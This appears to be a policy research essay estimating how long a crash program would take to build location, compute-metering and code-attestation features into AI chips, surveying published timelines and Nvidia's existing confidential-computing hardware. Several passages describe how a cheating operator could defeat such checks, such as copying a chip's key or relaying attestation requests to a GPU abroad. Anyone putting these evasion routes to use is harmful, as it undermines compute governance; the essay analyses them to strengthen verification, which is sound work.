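# How fast a crash program could build verification features into AI chips

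## What would a crash program have to build, and how is an AI chip made?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for training and running AI models; Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best-known kind. A verification feature is a function in or on such a chip that lets an outside party check a claim about the chip's location, identity or use. Most of the hardware for this does not yet exist in a form that rival states would trust. A crash program, in which a government puts speed first, pays for parallel attempts and accepts waste, might produce it sooner. How much sooner depends on what the program has to build and on how design teams and factories develop and make chips.

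The demand for verification features comes from a problem familiar from arms control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states may refuse an agreement they cannot check, because a state that limits its own AI development while a rival secretly continues puts itself at a disadvantage. They describe six ways of checking, including whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence gathering. Only one relies on security features built into the chip, but it gives the closest view of what the chip is doing.

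### Three claims a chip could support

One verification feature would check a chip's location. A server at a known site sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key that no other chip holds, and the server times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within roughly 1,000 kilometres of the server, and using several servers narrows the region. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a cheat gains little by delaying the replies, since a regulator can assume the worst about any chip that answers late. But copying the key into a second chip and leaving that chip where the first should be would defeat the scheme. In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's CSET, Jacob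 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judge timed pings the most feasible method if inspectors follow up the leads it produces, and add that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention.

To check the amount of computation, a meter on the chip counts clock cycles or arithmetic operations, and the chip signs the total. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but it relies on developers' own figures (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the number format usual for training. At 40% of that peak, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 2,900 H100s a hundred days. A verifier therefore needs the total across thousands of chips and some assurance that the operator left none out.

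The third claim, which code ran, is the most informative and the hardest to prove. As a program loads, the chip computes a hash of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. The verifier compares this with the hash of a program that both sides have already inspected. Baker and colleagues think that checking compliance with most rules on AI ultimately means establishing which models, data and code the operator used, then running the agreed tests on them.

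These claims all depend on the same few parts. The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its secret keys and checks the first code it runs, and every other security claim depends on it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how the chip starts up. Code in permanent memory runs first, and under secure boot, the chip refuses to start any further software that lacks a valid signature. It can also record a hash of each stage as it loads. Attestation is a signed statement of that record, which others can check against a certificate from the manufacturer. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of the processor that isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator can't read or alter it.

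Without the certificate, the verifier knows only that some key signed some number. Relying on it means trusting the manufacturer, and a Chinese inspector reading an attestation from an American data center may not want to trust an American company. For this reason, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) insist in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the design must be open source and that all parties must be able to monitor its supply chain.

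### Who is attacking, and how hard

Ordinary chip security mostly protects a machine's users from other people, but verification features have to guard against the user. Secretly evading an agreement could bring large economic or military gains, and the holder can keep the chip in its own building for as long as it likes. Some of the laboratory tools for attacking a chip are also getting cheaper, O'Gara and colleagues note, including electron microscopes that image a circuit and ion beams that can rewire one. Because keys could be stolen, Wayne Tee and Jonathan Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to recognise a chip by its physical quirks instead.

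The literature repeatedly describes two kinds of defence. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has interfered with it, but does not stop the interference. Tamper-proof hardware is meant to resist interference or disable itself, for instance by wiping its keys when something breaks a mesh of sensing wires around the chip. O'Gara and colleagues define "tamper-proof" relative to the abilities and budget of the attackers that matter, so hardware that would stop a smuggler might not stop a national laboratory.

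Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers sorted those attackers into three settings in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. A company with a reputation to lose might fit here. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend heavily but still need to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and do not mind being discovered.

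The schedule depends on how adversarial the setting is. In a minimally adversarial setting, the kinds of security features that chip firms already sell may be enough. Defending against covert attackers requires tamper-evident hardware and in-person inspections. Defending against open attackers requires tamper-proof hardware. Most existing work on tamper-proofing concerns smart cards and other small devices that produce little heat, whereas an AI chip gives off hundreds of watts that any enclosure has to let out.

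Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that can resist highly motivated states, which fits a view of agreements between great powers as openly adversarial. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues the opposite, using a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A member who cheats wants to stay in the agreement, and so has to hide the cheating. Cheating is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the gain from cheating. If the loss would be five times the gain, any detection rate above 20% will deter. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion from a comparison with nuclear inspections, and takes tamper evidence as the proper standard.

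This seems right for an agreement with working inspections, because a state that openly tears off the seals has left the agreement, and the others can respond. But the inequality depends on *C*. A government that expected a few months of secret training to give it a lasting lead might think nobody could punish it afterwards, and then no realistic detection rate would be high enough to deter it.

### From idea to working chip

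Designing a leading AI chip and bringing it to market ordinarily takes years, and making the wafers alone takes months. Architects first decide what the chip must do, how fast, and with how much power, and which blocks it will contain. The difficult decisions about a verification feature come at this stage: which block holds the keys, which counters that block can read, and whether the main processor can run without that block's authorization.

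Logic designers then describe the circuit's behaviour in a hardware description language, a kind of code that specifies what the circuit does on each tick of its clock. They usually buy or download some blocks ready-made, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are open-source designs for a root of trust.

Engineers next check the design while it is still only code. They simulate it under many inputs, and for the most critical parts they use formal verification, which proves mathematically that the circuit meets its specification. They may also load the design into a reprogrammable chip to see whether real software starts on it. Checking takes up as much as 70% of the time spent on the early part of a design, according to *FIXME* (2025), a paper on using language models for this work. Security is harder to check because attackers look for inputs that nobody thought to simulate, and a formal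 proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down.

In synthesis, software converts the checked description into logic gates. Layout engineers then place the gates, route the wires between them and confirm that signals arrive on time. *Reasoning Across Scales* (2026) warns students of chip design that a late optimization may force the team to reopen earlier decisions. Adding a security block late can therefore disturb parts of the chip unrelated to security. Once the layout meets the factory's rules, the team hands over the finished file, a step called tape-out.

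The factory, or foundry, now makes the mask set, the patterned plates used to print the chip's layers. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. Machines coat a disc of silicon, the wafer, with a light-sensitive film, project a mask's pattern onto it, etch or deposit material where the pattern allows, and repeat this layer by layer. They build the transistors first, then add a dozen or more layers of metal wiring on top.

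A finished wafer holds dozens of large processors. To turn them into AI chips, a packaging plant cuts up the wafer and mounts each working processor beside stacks of high-speed memory, which other companies make. The base they are mounted on carries thousands of fine connections between them. The processor is of little use for AI without that memory close by, so a shortage of either part delays the finished chips.

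Engineers then switch the chip on and check power, clock and reset, in that order, before they try the debugging port and any software. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) lays out this sequence. Next, they validate the chip by running real workloads for weeks at different temperatures and voltages. Engineers could inspect any signal in the design before manufacture, but they can see very little in finished silicon, which is why *SynFuzz* (2025), a paper on errors in chip-design software, calls checking at this stage more complex and more costly. If they find a fault, they may work around it in firmware. Otherwise they make an engineering change order, a small and controlled correction to the design, and pay for a respin, which is another manufacturing pass with changed masks. Volume production begins when the chip works and enough of each wafer is usable.

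A chip meant for rival states needs two checks that a commercial chip can do without. First, skilled attackers have to try to break its physical defences, and they need finished chips to practise on. Second, someone has to show that the silicon matches the published design, because a malicious change could be made at synthesis or at the factory. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still have to work out how to compare a scanned chip with its design code.

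### Four depths of change

A verification feature can enter this sequence at different points, and a deeper change means repeating more of it.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages the chip. New firmware doesn't require a factory. The manufacturer writes, tests and signs it, and can send it to the installed base (all the AI chips already in use). CNAS proposes using firmware for early versions of an operating licence, a key that the chip's holder must renew to keep the chip running. Ansari considers adapting the H100's existing operation counters the cheapest way to meter computation, but also the weakest against a determined attacker, because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

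The circuit board holds the packaged chip, its power supply and its connections. Builders can add a separate security chip here, tap the network cables or seal the whole assembly in a box. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) that Petrie and colleagues propose can be built at this level. An auditable "guarantee processor" shares a protective enclosure with the AI chip and sits between it and the outside world, where it can read everything that passes. The AI chip could stay as it is, but somebody would still have to design or buy the guarantee processor. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a simpler approach that puts off-the-shelf equipment around existing chips and needs no newly designed silicon, but it relies heavily on guards, access controls and inspection of the wiring.

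A change to only the metal layers alters the wires above the transistors but leaves the transistors as they are. Design teams often scatter spare gates across a chip for such changes, and the factory can set aside part-finished wafers that have transistors but no wiring yet. A metal-layer change might repair a flaw in an existing security block, permanently disconnect a debugging port, or connect an existing counter to the root of trust, but it cannot add a secure processor.

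Any feature that needs new transistors requires new silicon, with a new layout, a full mask set and a complete pass through the factory, almost regardless of the feature's size. James Petrie's design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) places small security blocks throughout the chip, each able to shut down the logic around it. Ansari estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100, but adding them would still require all of those steps.

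Building a feature deeper into the chip does not always make it more secure. Petrie's blocks are exposed because no single protective boundary surrounds them, and they compensate by being numerous. Ansari considers one guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure easier to harden, but everything then depends on that processor. A crash program might reasonably start at several depths at once, releasing firmware while new silicon is still being designed.

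### Three meanings of "ready"

A forecast that verification hardware could be "ready" by some date may refer to a working prototype, the first chips shipped, or enough chips in use to support an agreement. People often confuse these, and even careful readiness scales can fail to separate them. Ansari's top grade, "currently deployable", includes both functional prototypes and production systems.

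A prototype shows that the idea works in a lab. Tee and Happel's fingerprinting, which re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, is at this stage. The first shipped chips have passed validation and come off a production line that can make more of them, and inspectors can start practicing on them. Reaching these two milestones is not enough for a government to verify that its rival has stopped training large models.

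The verification features have to cover nearly all the chips that could do the training, including old ones that remain usable after a better chip goes on sale. The the number of old chips keeps growing while engineers work on the replacement, so O'Gara and colleagues put a high value on anything that operators can retrofit. Otherwise somebody has to replace the old chips, lock them away under guard or wait for them to wear out. Suppose a country owns a million chips of the H100's class and fits 99% of them with perfect verification features. The remaining 10,000 could carry out three secret training runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the same time, each taking about a hundred days.

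## How long do published estimates say it would take?

Published estimates range from about a month to twelve years, and none were made for a crash program. They mostly cover different tasks, such as a firmware update, a laboratory prototype, or the replacement of nearly every AI chip in the major data centers. Estimates for comparable tasks are much closer together. Most people who have made estimates expect development to take one and a half to four years once capable engineers are at work, and then another two to five years before most of the chips that matter have the feature. Hardware that could withstand a hostile state without on-site inspectors might take twice as long to develop.

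### Eighteen months to four years

Later writers rely most on an estimate that CNAS published in January 2024. Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware and software were valid and current, along with its operating licence if the rules required one. They thought existing chips already had some of the parts, and that firms could probably add the rest with "moderate development effort". Physical security would be harder, and they estimated that leading firms could achieve it with as little as 18 months of "involved technical effort", or as much as four years.

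This estimate runs from when leading chip firms assign engineers to the project until the security works. It leaves out the time a government would need to persuade or order the firms to start. Filling data centers with the new chips would take a further four years, according to an estimate Ansari attributes to the same report.

It is less clear which level of security the range refers to. The report's summary gives 18 months to four years for tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing together, although these are very different jobs. A table in the full report separates the settings and gives times for a minimal solution and an ideal one. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay from early 2026, takes a figure of four to eight years for full tamper-proofing from this table. On that reading, the hardest case would take at least four years, which is the longest time in the summary's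 range. The summary's range would suit an agreement with inspectors, who need only tamper-evident hardware, but it would be too short by a factor of two or more for an agreement between hostile states without inspections.

The essay calls this the best expert forecast available but finds many problems with it. The forecast doesn't include cost estimates. It also seems to assume that chip companies would lead the work, which they haven't done for tamper-evidence or tamper-proofing. Startups have begun selling or developing physical protection for servers, but too little information is public to tell how close their products are to the ideal. The essay subtracts about a year from the longer range to account for progress since 2024, though this adjustment is quite uncertain.

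The hardened chips had not appeared by July 2025, eighteen months after January 2024. This hardly counts against the estimate, because it was conditional on work that the leading firms had not taken up. Nobody has therefore tested the estimate, almost three years after it came out.

Ansari also extends the figure beyond what CNAS was timing, using the 18 months to four years for three mechanisms that an international agreement would need most: metering on the chip, hardware that enforces limits, and cryptographic proof of training. This is reasonable for the first two, since both depend on the kind of secure hardware that CNAS was timing. But proof of training requires a developer to save snapshots of a model as it learns, so that an inspector can replay parts of the process and check whether they match. Ansari notes elsewhere in the same paper that researchers have yet to work out protocols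 for this that are both efficient and provably secure, and chip firms can't supply that missing protocol by building a better security module.

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Kulp, Gonzales, Smith and colleagues (2024), is relevant to the schedule mainly for its engineering detail. One of its proposals, as Ansari describes it, is an offline licence that would cut a GPU to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expired. Kulp and colleagues compare this to a product Intel already sold, which let customers pay to unlock features of a processor they owned. Commercial precedents like this support the low end of the CNAS range, at least for features that don't need to survive an attack by a state.

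### How deep the change goes

A 2026 forum post gives separate estimates depending on how deep in the hardware the change goes. The estimates are based on the writer's experience and conversations with semiconductor companies, so they have the most direct link to the industry of any published figures. New firmware could take a few weeks, but one or two months is more realistic. On the circuit board, a manufacturer could add a small controller within a few months, while changing the memory would depend on a supply that is tight and hard to redirect. Changing the silicon would take more than two years.

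For example, the post suggests that a controller on the board could hash a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) as they pass to the processor. A chip that only answers users' questions loads the same sets of weights repeatedly, while training constantly changes the weights, so the number of different hashes would keep growing. The method is far from perfect, because a chip can update weights inside its own packaged memory, where a controller on the board can't detect the change.

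The estimate of more than two years for silicon comes from Nvidia's product calendar. When the post appeared, Nvidia was selling its Blackwell generation and expected to release the next one, Rubin, later in 2026, followed by Feynman in 2028. Rubin's design was too far along for a change to the silicon. Feynman would therefore be the first generation that could include a new verification feature, and only if Nvidia could accept the change immediately and engineers already knew exactly what to build. The estimate thus covers ordinary design and production but no research.

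If changing the silicon takes over two years even when everyone knows what to change, leading firms can't invent, design and ship a hardened chip in the 18 months CNAS gives. Both figures can be right if the 18 months covers engineering work that ends before mass production, or if the quickest version leaves the silicon alone and adds protection around it. Either way, 18 months is a poor guide to when the first hardened chips would leave the factory.

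*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists Nvidia's data-center architectures since 2016 and finds a new one about every one to two years. A security team that finishes its work just after the engineers have settled the next design may have to wait that long for another chance.

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* ranks the options in the same order but gives no dates. Petrie says the fastest option to deploy is a firmware off-switch that uses the chip's existing security hardware. The security blocks he proposes scattering across the chip would have to wait for upcoming generations of chips.

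### Working around the chip

If new chips take that long, a version of FlexHEG that operators can add to existing chips looks attractive, and its estimated timelines are shorter. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that a team could likely design and test one such version in less than two years.

They consider a demanding case, an agreement between countries such as the United States and China in which well-resourced states try to cheat, and describe an enclosure that might destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They also assume "substantial political will", meaning committed support from decision-makers. They drew on existing literature and discussions with experts, and they call their feasibility estimates rough.

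Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under two years is much shorter than the four to eight years estimated for full tamper-proofing, partly because the end points differ. A design that has passed its makers' tests must still be manufactured and withstand attacks in a hostile laboratory. FlexHEG's inventors, Petrie and colleagues, whom Ansari quotes, are more cautious about security. They are confident that some variant is feasible, but warn that early versions might have to compromise on security and that reaching a high physical standard "could take several years". So it seems fairer to read Scher and Thiergart's figure as the time to a first usable version, which inspectors would have to back up.

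In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (August 2025), Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who helped develop FlexHEG, proposed a three-year public research program with a budget of around $30 million. The program would build FlexHEG's guarantee processor and enclosure, with a secure way of updating the firmware, and end with a mature prototype at technology readiness level 5 or 6. The scale runs from 1, a bare idea, to 9, a system proven in use, and a prototype at level 5 or 6 has worked in realistic conditions.

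They say full production readiness need not be the goal. Companies would take over the prototype and work out its energy costs, its effect on performance and its maintenance. There is no estimate for how long this second stage would take. On the same scale, Ansari places FlexHEG at level 2 or 3 today and counts a mechanism as deployable only from level 7. Three years and $30 million would therefore move the technology up about three levels and leave it short of deployment.

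The two proposals also disagree about who should do the work. CNAS wanted most of the research to happen inside the firms that build and sell AI chips at scale, with outside laboratories perhaps developing the tamper-proof enclosures. Ammann and Dalrymple think no company in the industry has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives, certainly not in time for the data centers being built over the next few years. The choice affects the schedule because an outside team could start without Nvidia's permission but would later have to fit its design to chips it did not make, while a team inside Nvidia would already know the chips but have little commercial reason to hurry.

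The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centers "within a few years if serious efforts are made". This is the most useful estimate for a government because it covers what a treaty would need. The report deliberately uses pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It also concludes that states could check some agreements with existing hardware. One scheme for the harder agreements is to build narrow-purpose verification equipment and install it in data centers, which also avoids waiting for a new generation of AI chips.

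An estimate of "a few years" is hard to plan around because it could mean two years or five, and that difference could decide whether an agreement arrives before or after the systems it is meant to control. Other work from 2025 is even vaguer. The proposal for six separate ways of checking compliance lists research problems but gives no dates. O'Gara and colleagues list lead time as needing further investigation, although CNAS had published a numerical estimate sixteen months earlier.

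### Getting the feature into most of the chips

In their April 2025 report on international uses of FlexHEG, James Petrie and Onni Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to reach wide use. That includes one to four years for design, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to replace the old ones. They think the whole process could take two to four years if the parts turn out to be easy to retrofit or if firmware is enough.

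An easy retrofit would save between 1.7 and 3.9 years, about as long as the entire design stage is estimated to take. For a government in a hurry, this is probably the most useful published figure. It is a reason to put much of a crash program's early effort into finding out whether a retrofit works, even though parts added after manufacture are easier to attack than parts built in.

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* also estimates the time to wide use. For tamper-proof chips, it starts with the four to eight years in the CNAS table, subtracts one for recent progress, and adds three to five to replace the chips at major data centers, giving six to twelve years from early 2026. For retrofitted tamper-evident hardware, it adds one to four years of development and two to four years of deployment, for a total of three to eight.

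Some of these steps are less solid than others. According to a calculation in a footnote, the industry would need only about 1.4 years to reproduce the stock of chips at major data centers. The final estimate is three to five years, to allow for slower production, delivery and installation. These delays are real, but the time added for them is a guess, and it is more than the original 1.4 years.

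The essay includes a delay of about a year that the other estimates leave out, because chip companies will probably not make a full effort until officials have drafted a policy and told them what to build. A crash program might cut that delay to a few months, but someone would still have to decide what the chips should prove and to whom.

Adding ranges this way also widens them. The total is six years only if development and replacement both go as well as they reasonably could, and twelve only if both go badly. If the delays in the two stages have different causes, a total near either end is less likely than the range suggests. A shared cause, such as a shortage of factory capacity, would make the extremes more likely than separate causes would.

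The table counts every estimate from January 2027 and assumes that engineers are hired and companies are cooperating by then. Rows are ordered by finishing point, from nearest to furthest.

| Estimate | What exists at the end | Time from start of work | If work began in January 2027 | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post, 2026 | Firmware for existing chips, only as secure as those chips | 1 to 2 months | February or March 2027 | Experience and talks with chip firms |
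| Forum post, 2026 | A small controller added to the circuit board | A few months | During 2027 | The same |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | One version of FlexHEG, tested and ready to retrofit | Under 2 years | By the end of 2028 | Literature and expert discussions |
| Ammann and Dalrymple, August 2025 | A mature prototype, not yet a product | 3 years | Early 2030 | Judgement, as part of a funding proposal |
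| CNAS, January 2024 | Hardened chip security, probably short of full tamper-proofing | 1.5 to 4 years | Mid-2028 to early 2031 | Expert judgement |
| CNAS table, as read in *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Full tamper-proofing | 4 to 8 years | 2031 to 2035 | Expert judgement |
| Forum post, 2026 | First chips with a new feature in the silicon, if no research is needed | Over 2 years | 2029 or later | Nvidia's product calendar and talks with chip firms |
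| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025 | Working checks on AI in data centers | "A few years" | No firm date | Analysis with pessimistic assumptions |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | FlexHEG in wide use, if retrofit or firmware is easy | 2 to 4 years | 2029 to 2031 | Judgement |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | FlexHEG in wide use through new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 | Judgement plus a replacement calculation |
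| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, early 2026 | Retrofitted tamper-evident hardware in wide use | 3 to 8 years | 2030 to 2035 | CNAS and a FlexHEG report |
| Ansari, April 2026 | On-chip mechanisms in wide use | 5.5 to 8 years | Mid-2032 to 2035 | Repeats CNAS |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, early 2026 | Tamper-proof chips throughout major data centers | 6 to 12 years | 2033 to 2039 | CNAS, adjusted, plus a rough replacement estimate |

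Replacing old chips takes up much of the time in the longer estimates. It accounts for between half and three quarters of the total in Petrie and Aarne's range for new chips, and almost exactly the same share in the figures Ansari repeats. A program that halved the development time but didn't speed up replacement would shorten Petrie and Aarne's 7.9 years to 5.9.

### How many separate estimates are there?

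The table has thirteen rows but far fewer independent opinions. Four of the best-known estimates come from a group of six people, several of whom have worked closely together. Onni Aarne co-wrote the report that CNAS produced with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. While at that institute, he also wrote the first long FlexHEG report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), with Petrie, Ammann and Dalrymple. Petrie and Aarne then published their own estimate in April 2025, and Ammann and Dalrymple published theirs that August.

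Most of the other estimates draw on this group. Ansari repeats the CNAS range without rederiving it. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* adjusts the CNAS numbers and takes its retrofit figure from a FlexHEG report. Scher and Thiergart consulted their own experts, but they were estimating how long Petrie's device would take to build, and they cite both his work and Aarne's. *How to Catch a GPU*, a taxonomy from July 2026, lists the same few sources: CNAS, RAND, FlexHEG, the Oxford Martin report and the six-part verification scheme.

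Agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. CNAS gives up to four years for development, as do Petrie and Aarne, but Aarne worked on both reports, so both figures may well reflect one person's judgement. This overlap isn't sinister, since the field is tiny and the people who know most about a device are usually the ones who designed it.

There are also reasons to expect these estimates to be somewhat optimistic. People who invent a device tend to see how it could work before they see everything that will go wrong with it. Ammann and Dalrymple were also asking for funding, which may have given them a reason to keep their estimate of three years and $30 million within what a research agency could approve. The estimate could still be right.

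The forum post and the Oxford Martin report are more independent of this group, and they give some support to its conclusions. The post estimates that new silicon would take more than two years, reasoning instead from what Nvidia can fit into its next products. The Oxford Martin report estimates "a few years" after deliberately making the problem hard. However, the post is short and relies on unnamed contacts, and the report gives no precise number.

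Records from real projects would be better evidence. Nvidia knows how long it took to put a trusted execution environment on the H100, from the first decision to the first working customer system, and which parts of the job ran late. Apple, Intel and AMD must have similar records for their own security hardware. A government that wanted a realistic schedule could ask for these records, and a dozen such histories would probably be more useful than the whole table.

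### Has anyone estimated an emergency?

Most of these estimates assume more effort than is being made now. CNAS's estimate depends on involved work by leading firms, Scher and Thiergart's on political will, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's on serious efforts. None of these conditions amounts to a crash program, in which a government might pay for five competing designs, expecting to discard four, and order the factory to put the fifth ahead of everything else.

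Ammann and Dalrymple come closer to describing a crash program, since they name speed as one of their program's three ingredients and set a time limit. But they treat two ways of organizing it as alternatives. A program in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could fund separate teams to try competing ideas. A single focused research organization would be more tightly integrated and could move faster. A crash program could combine the two by running several focused organizations in competition and accepting the waste.

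Their $30 million budget is also tight. In the Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* (August 2026), Tim Fist, who also co-wrote the CNAS report, and colleagues report that a single rack-scale AI system can cost over $3 million and that an ideal cluster for prototyping in verification research might cost tens of millions. One such cluster could use up the whole budget, leaving nothing for chip design.

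The Institute for Progress report comes closer to describing a crash program than any earlier proposal. It calls for pursuing several approaches in parallel, building test hardware that teams can tamper with and break, and holding a competition that awards prizes to teams that cheat on mock agreements without getting caught. It also recommends a consortium to set deadlines for each technology and track progress toward them. But it does not estimate how long any of this would take. On creating a research organization devoted to verification, it refers readers to the essay by Ammann and Dalrymple that the institute had published a year earlier.

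No estimate covers an emergency, and the low end of the ordinary CNAS range for leading firms, 18 months to four years, is not a safe substitute. Nothing in the CNAS figures ties the low end to more money or urgency. The table behind them separates minimal solutions from ideal ones, so a shorter time may simply mean weaker security. A planner who chose 18 months to save time might give up the protection that made the chip worth building.

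*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives dates for what is feasible under "somewhat normal circumstances". It raises the possibility that alarmed governments might give the work very high priority, or that advanced AI might speed up the engineering, but it gives no separate dates for either case. It does roughly estimate how much government action would matter. The writer puts the chance of tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware going on sale before 2030 at about 70% with a significant governance initiative and 15% without one. With a 60% chance of such an initiative, the overall chance is 48%, which the writer rounds to 50%.

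Those odds look high for the government case. The essay's dates for developing tamper-proof hardware run from about 2029 to 2033, so most of the 70% has to come from tamper-evident products, and according to a footnote, the timing might be tight even for these. An "initiative" could also be anything from a domestic regulation to some preparation among allies. The comparison is still useful as one informed person's view that official demand is the main thing missing, but it doesn't show how many months a government would gain by doubling its budget.

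A real emergency might not leave time to develop anything. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* describes a scenario in which a president has to make critical decisions about advanced AI soon after a first emergency meeting. The writer expects no multiyear process to build up a technical staff that understands proposals for verifying computation, and expects governments to "move forward with what we have". Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verified even if states needed them very soon, because inspectors with enough access can make up for a lot of missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once if the states let them in.

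They also describe a limit on network connections that would need only minor changes to existing equipment. For example, a group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal links but have only a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still send text answers to users, but training a large model across many such groups would be very inefficient because the chips have to exchange large updates constantly. Inspectors could check the limit without reading the operator's code, but they would need physical access to the machines.

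Hurrying may also reduce trust. The Institute for Progress accepts that other governments might have less confidence in technology that the United States helped to develop, and that ideally they would take part in the work or at least be able to watch it, but it concludes that setting up quickly is probably more important than getting them on board. That may be right for domestic rules or an agreement among allies. For an agreement with China, a working chip could be ready in three years, but the estimates in the table leave out the several more years that both sides could then spend arguing about whether Chinese inspectors can trust the chip's reports.

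## How much of the needed security already exists on AI chips?

New firmware might take only a month or two because recent AI chips already contain most of the security parts it would use. Nvidia built those parts for cloud customers with medical or financial records, who wanted to rent GPUs without letting the data center's owner read their data. A crash program that reused the parts would also be relying on Nvidia's assumptions about who the attacker is.

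### What Nvidia's chips can already prove

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how Nvidia extended trusted execution environments from server CPUs to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia calls this arrangement confidential computing.

The scheme relies on a private signing key. Nvidia fuses this key into the silicon when it makes a GPU of the newer Blackwell generation, and no software or firmware can read it, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that once secure boot has accepted the firmware, hardware locks it against changes until the next reset.

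Secure boot alone would still accept an old firmware version that Nvidia signed but that has a known flaw. With rollback protection, the chip keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects older firmware (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). For example, operators who use these security modes on Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier (Nvidia, *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*).

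To run a protected job, the customer also needs a recent Intel or AMD CPU that can isolate a virtual machine from the server's owner. The CPU and GPU agree on a temporary key and encrypt everything that passes between them, and the GPU shuts off its debugging port. Before handing over any secrets, the customer has the GPU's attestation checked against reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware.

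This protection slows the chips only slightly. In Nvidia's tests of a large language model on its Blackwell Ultra chips, it cut output by 1.0% to 7.5%. The tests covered answering users' questions, and training could slow down more. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2% ordinarily, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% if top decision-makers supported the scheme.

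Nvidia's confidential computing took longer to build than its short list of parts suggests. The H100 went on sale in 2022. The version history in Nertney and Mandakolathur shows early access to confidential computing in July 2023 and general access in February 2024, so customers waited more than a year for software that fully used the security hardware they already owned. Even then, the eight GPUs in a Hopper server exchanged data unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypted those links, and the Vera Rubin generation after it extends protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs.

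AMD takes part in this scheme as a CPU maker. Its accelerators and Google's TPUs would need separate work. Accelerator designs are generally proprietary, and only the maker can sign new firmware, so Petrie and Aarne expect any firmware change to need substantial help from the designers. A government would have to bring in each company, because if only Nvidia's chips had a verification feature, a cheater could train on another company's chips.

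### What Nvidia's location software took

Nvidia has already turned these parts into something close to a verification feature. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where advanced AI chips are, to stop smuggling to China. In December, Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centers, later named Fleet Intelligence. The software can estimate a chip's location from its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services can, according to an Nvidia official in The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia presented the software as an optional tool for spotting overheating and faulty components, and said its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches.

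To set up the identity check, the operator installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects measurements of the firmware and settings from the GPU, which signs them with a key that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust. The agent then sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day or whenever the operator requests it.

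Nvidia's technical introduction covers all of this but doesn't explain the location method, and it matters how the timing is tied to the GPU's signed report. If the server times its exchange with the agent while the GPU signs its report separately, an operator could produce the right timing and a genuine signature by leaving the agent in an approved building and forwarding its requests to a GPU in another country.

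A version for suspicious governments would have to time the GPU's own signature, as a proper timed ping does, so that forwarding the request abroad would show up as delay. Every millisecond the chip spent signing would add about 100 kilometres to the radius in which it might be, so the firmware would have to reply quickly and take about the same time on every request. Nvidia could probably make this change without new silicon, since the key, the signing hardware and a secure way to send updates already exist.

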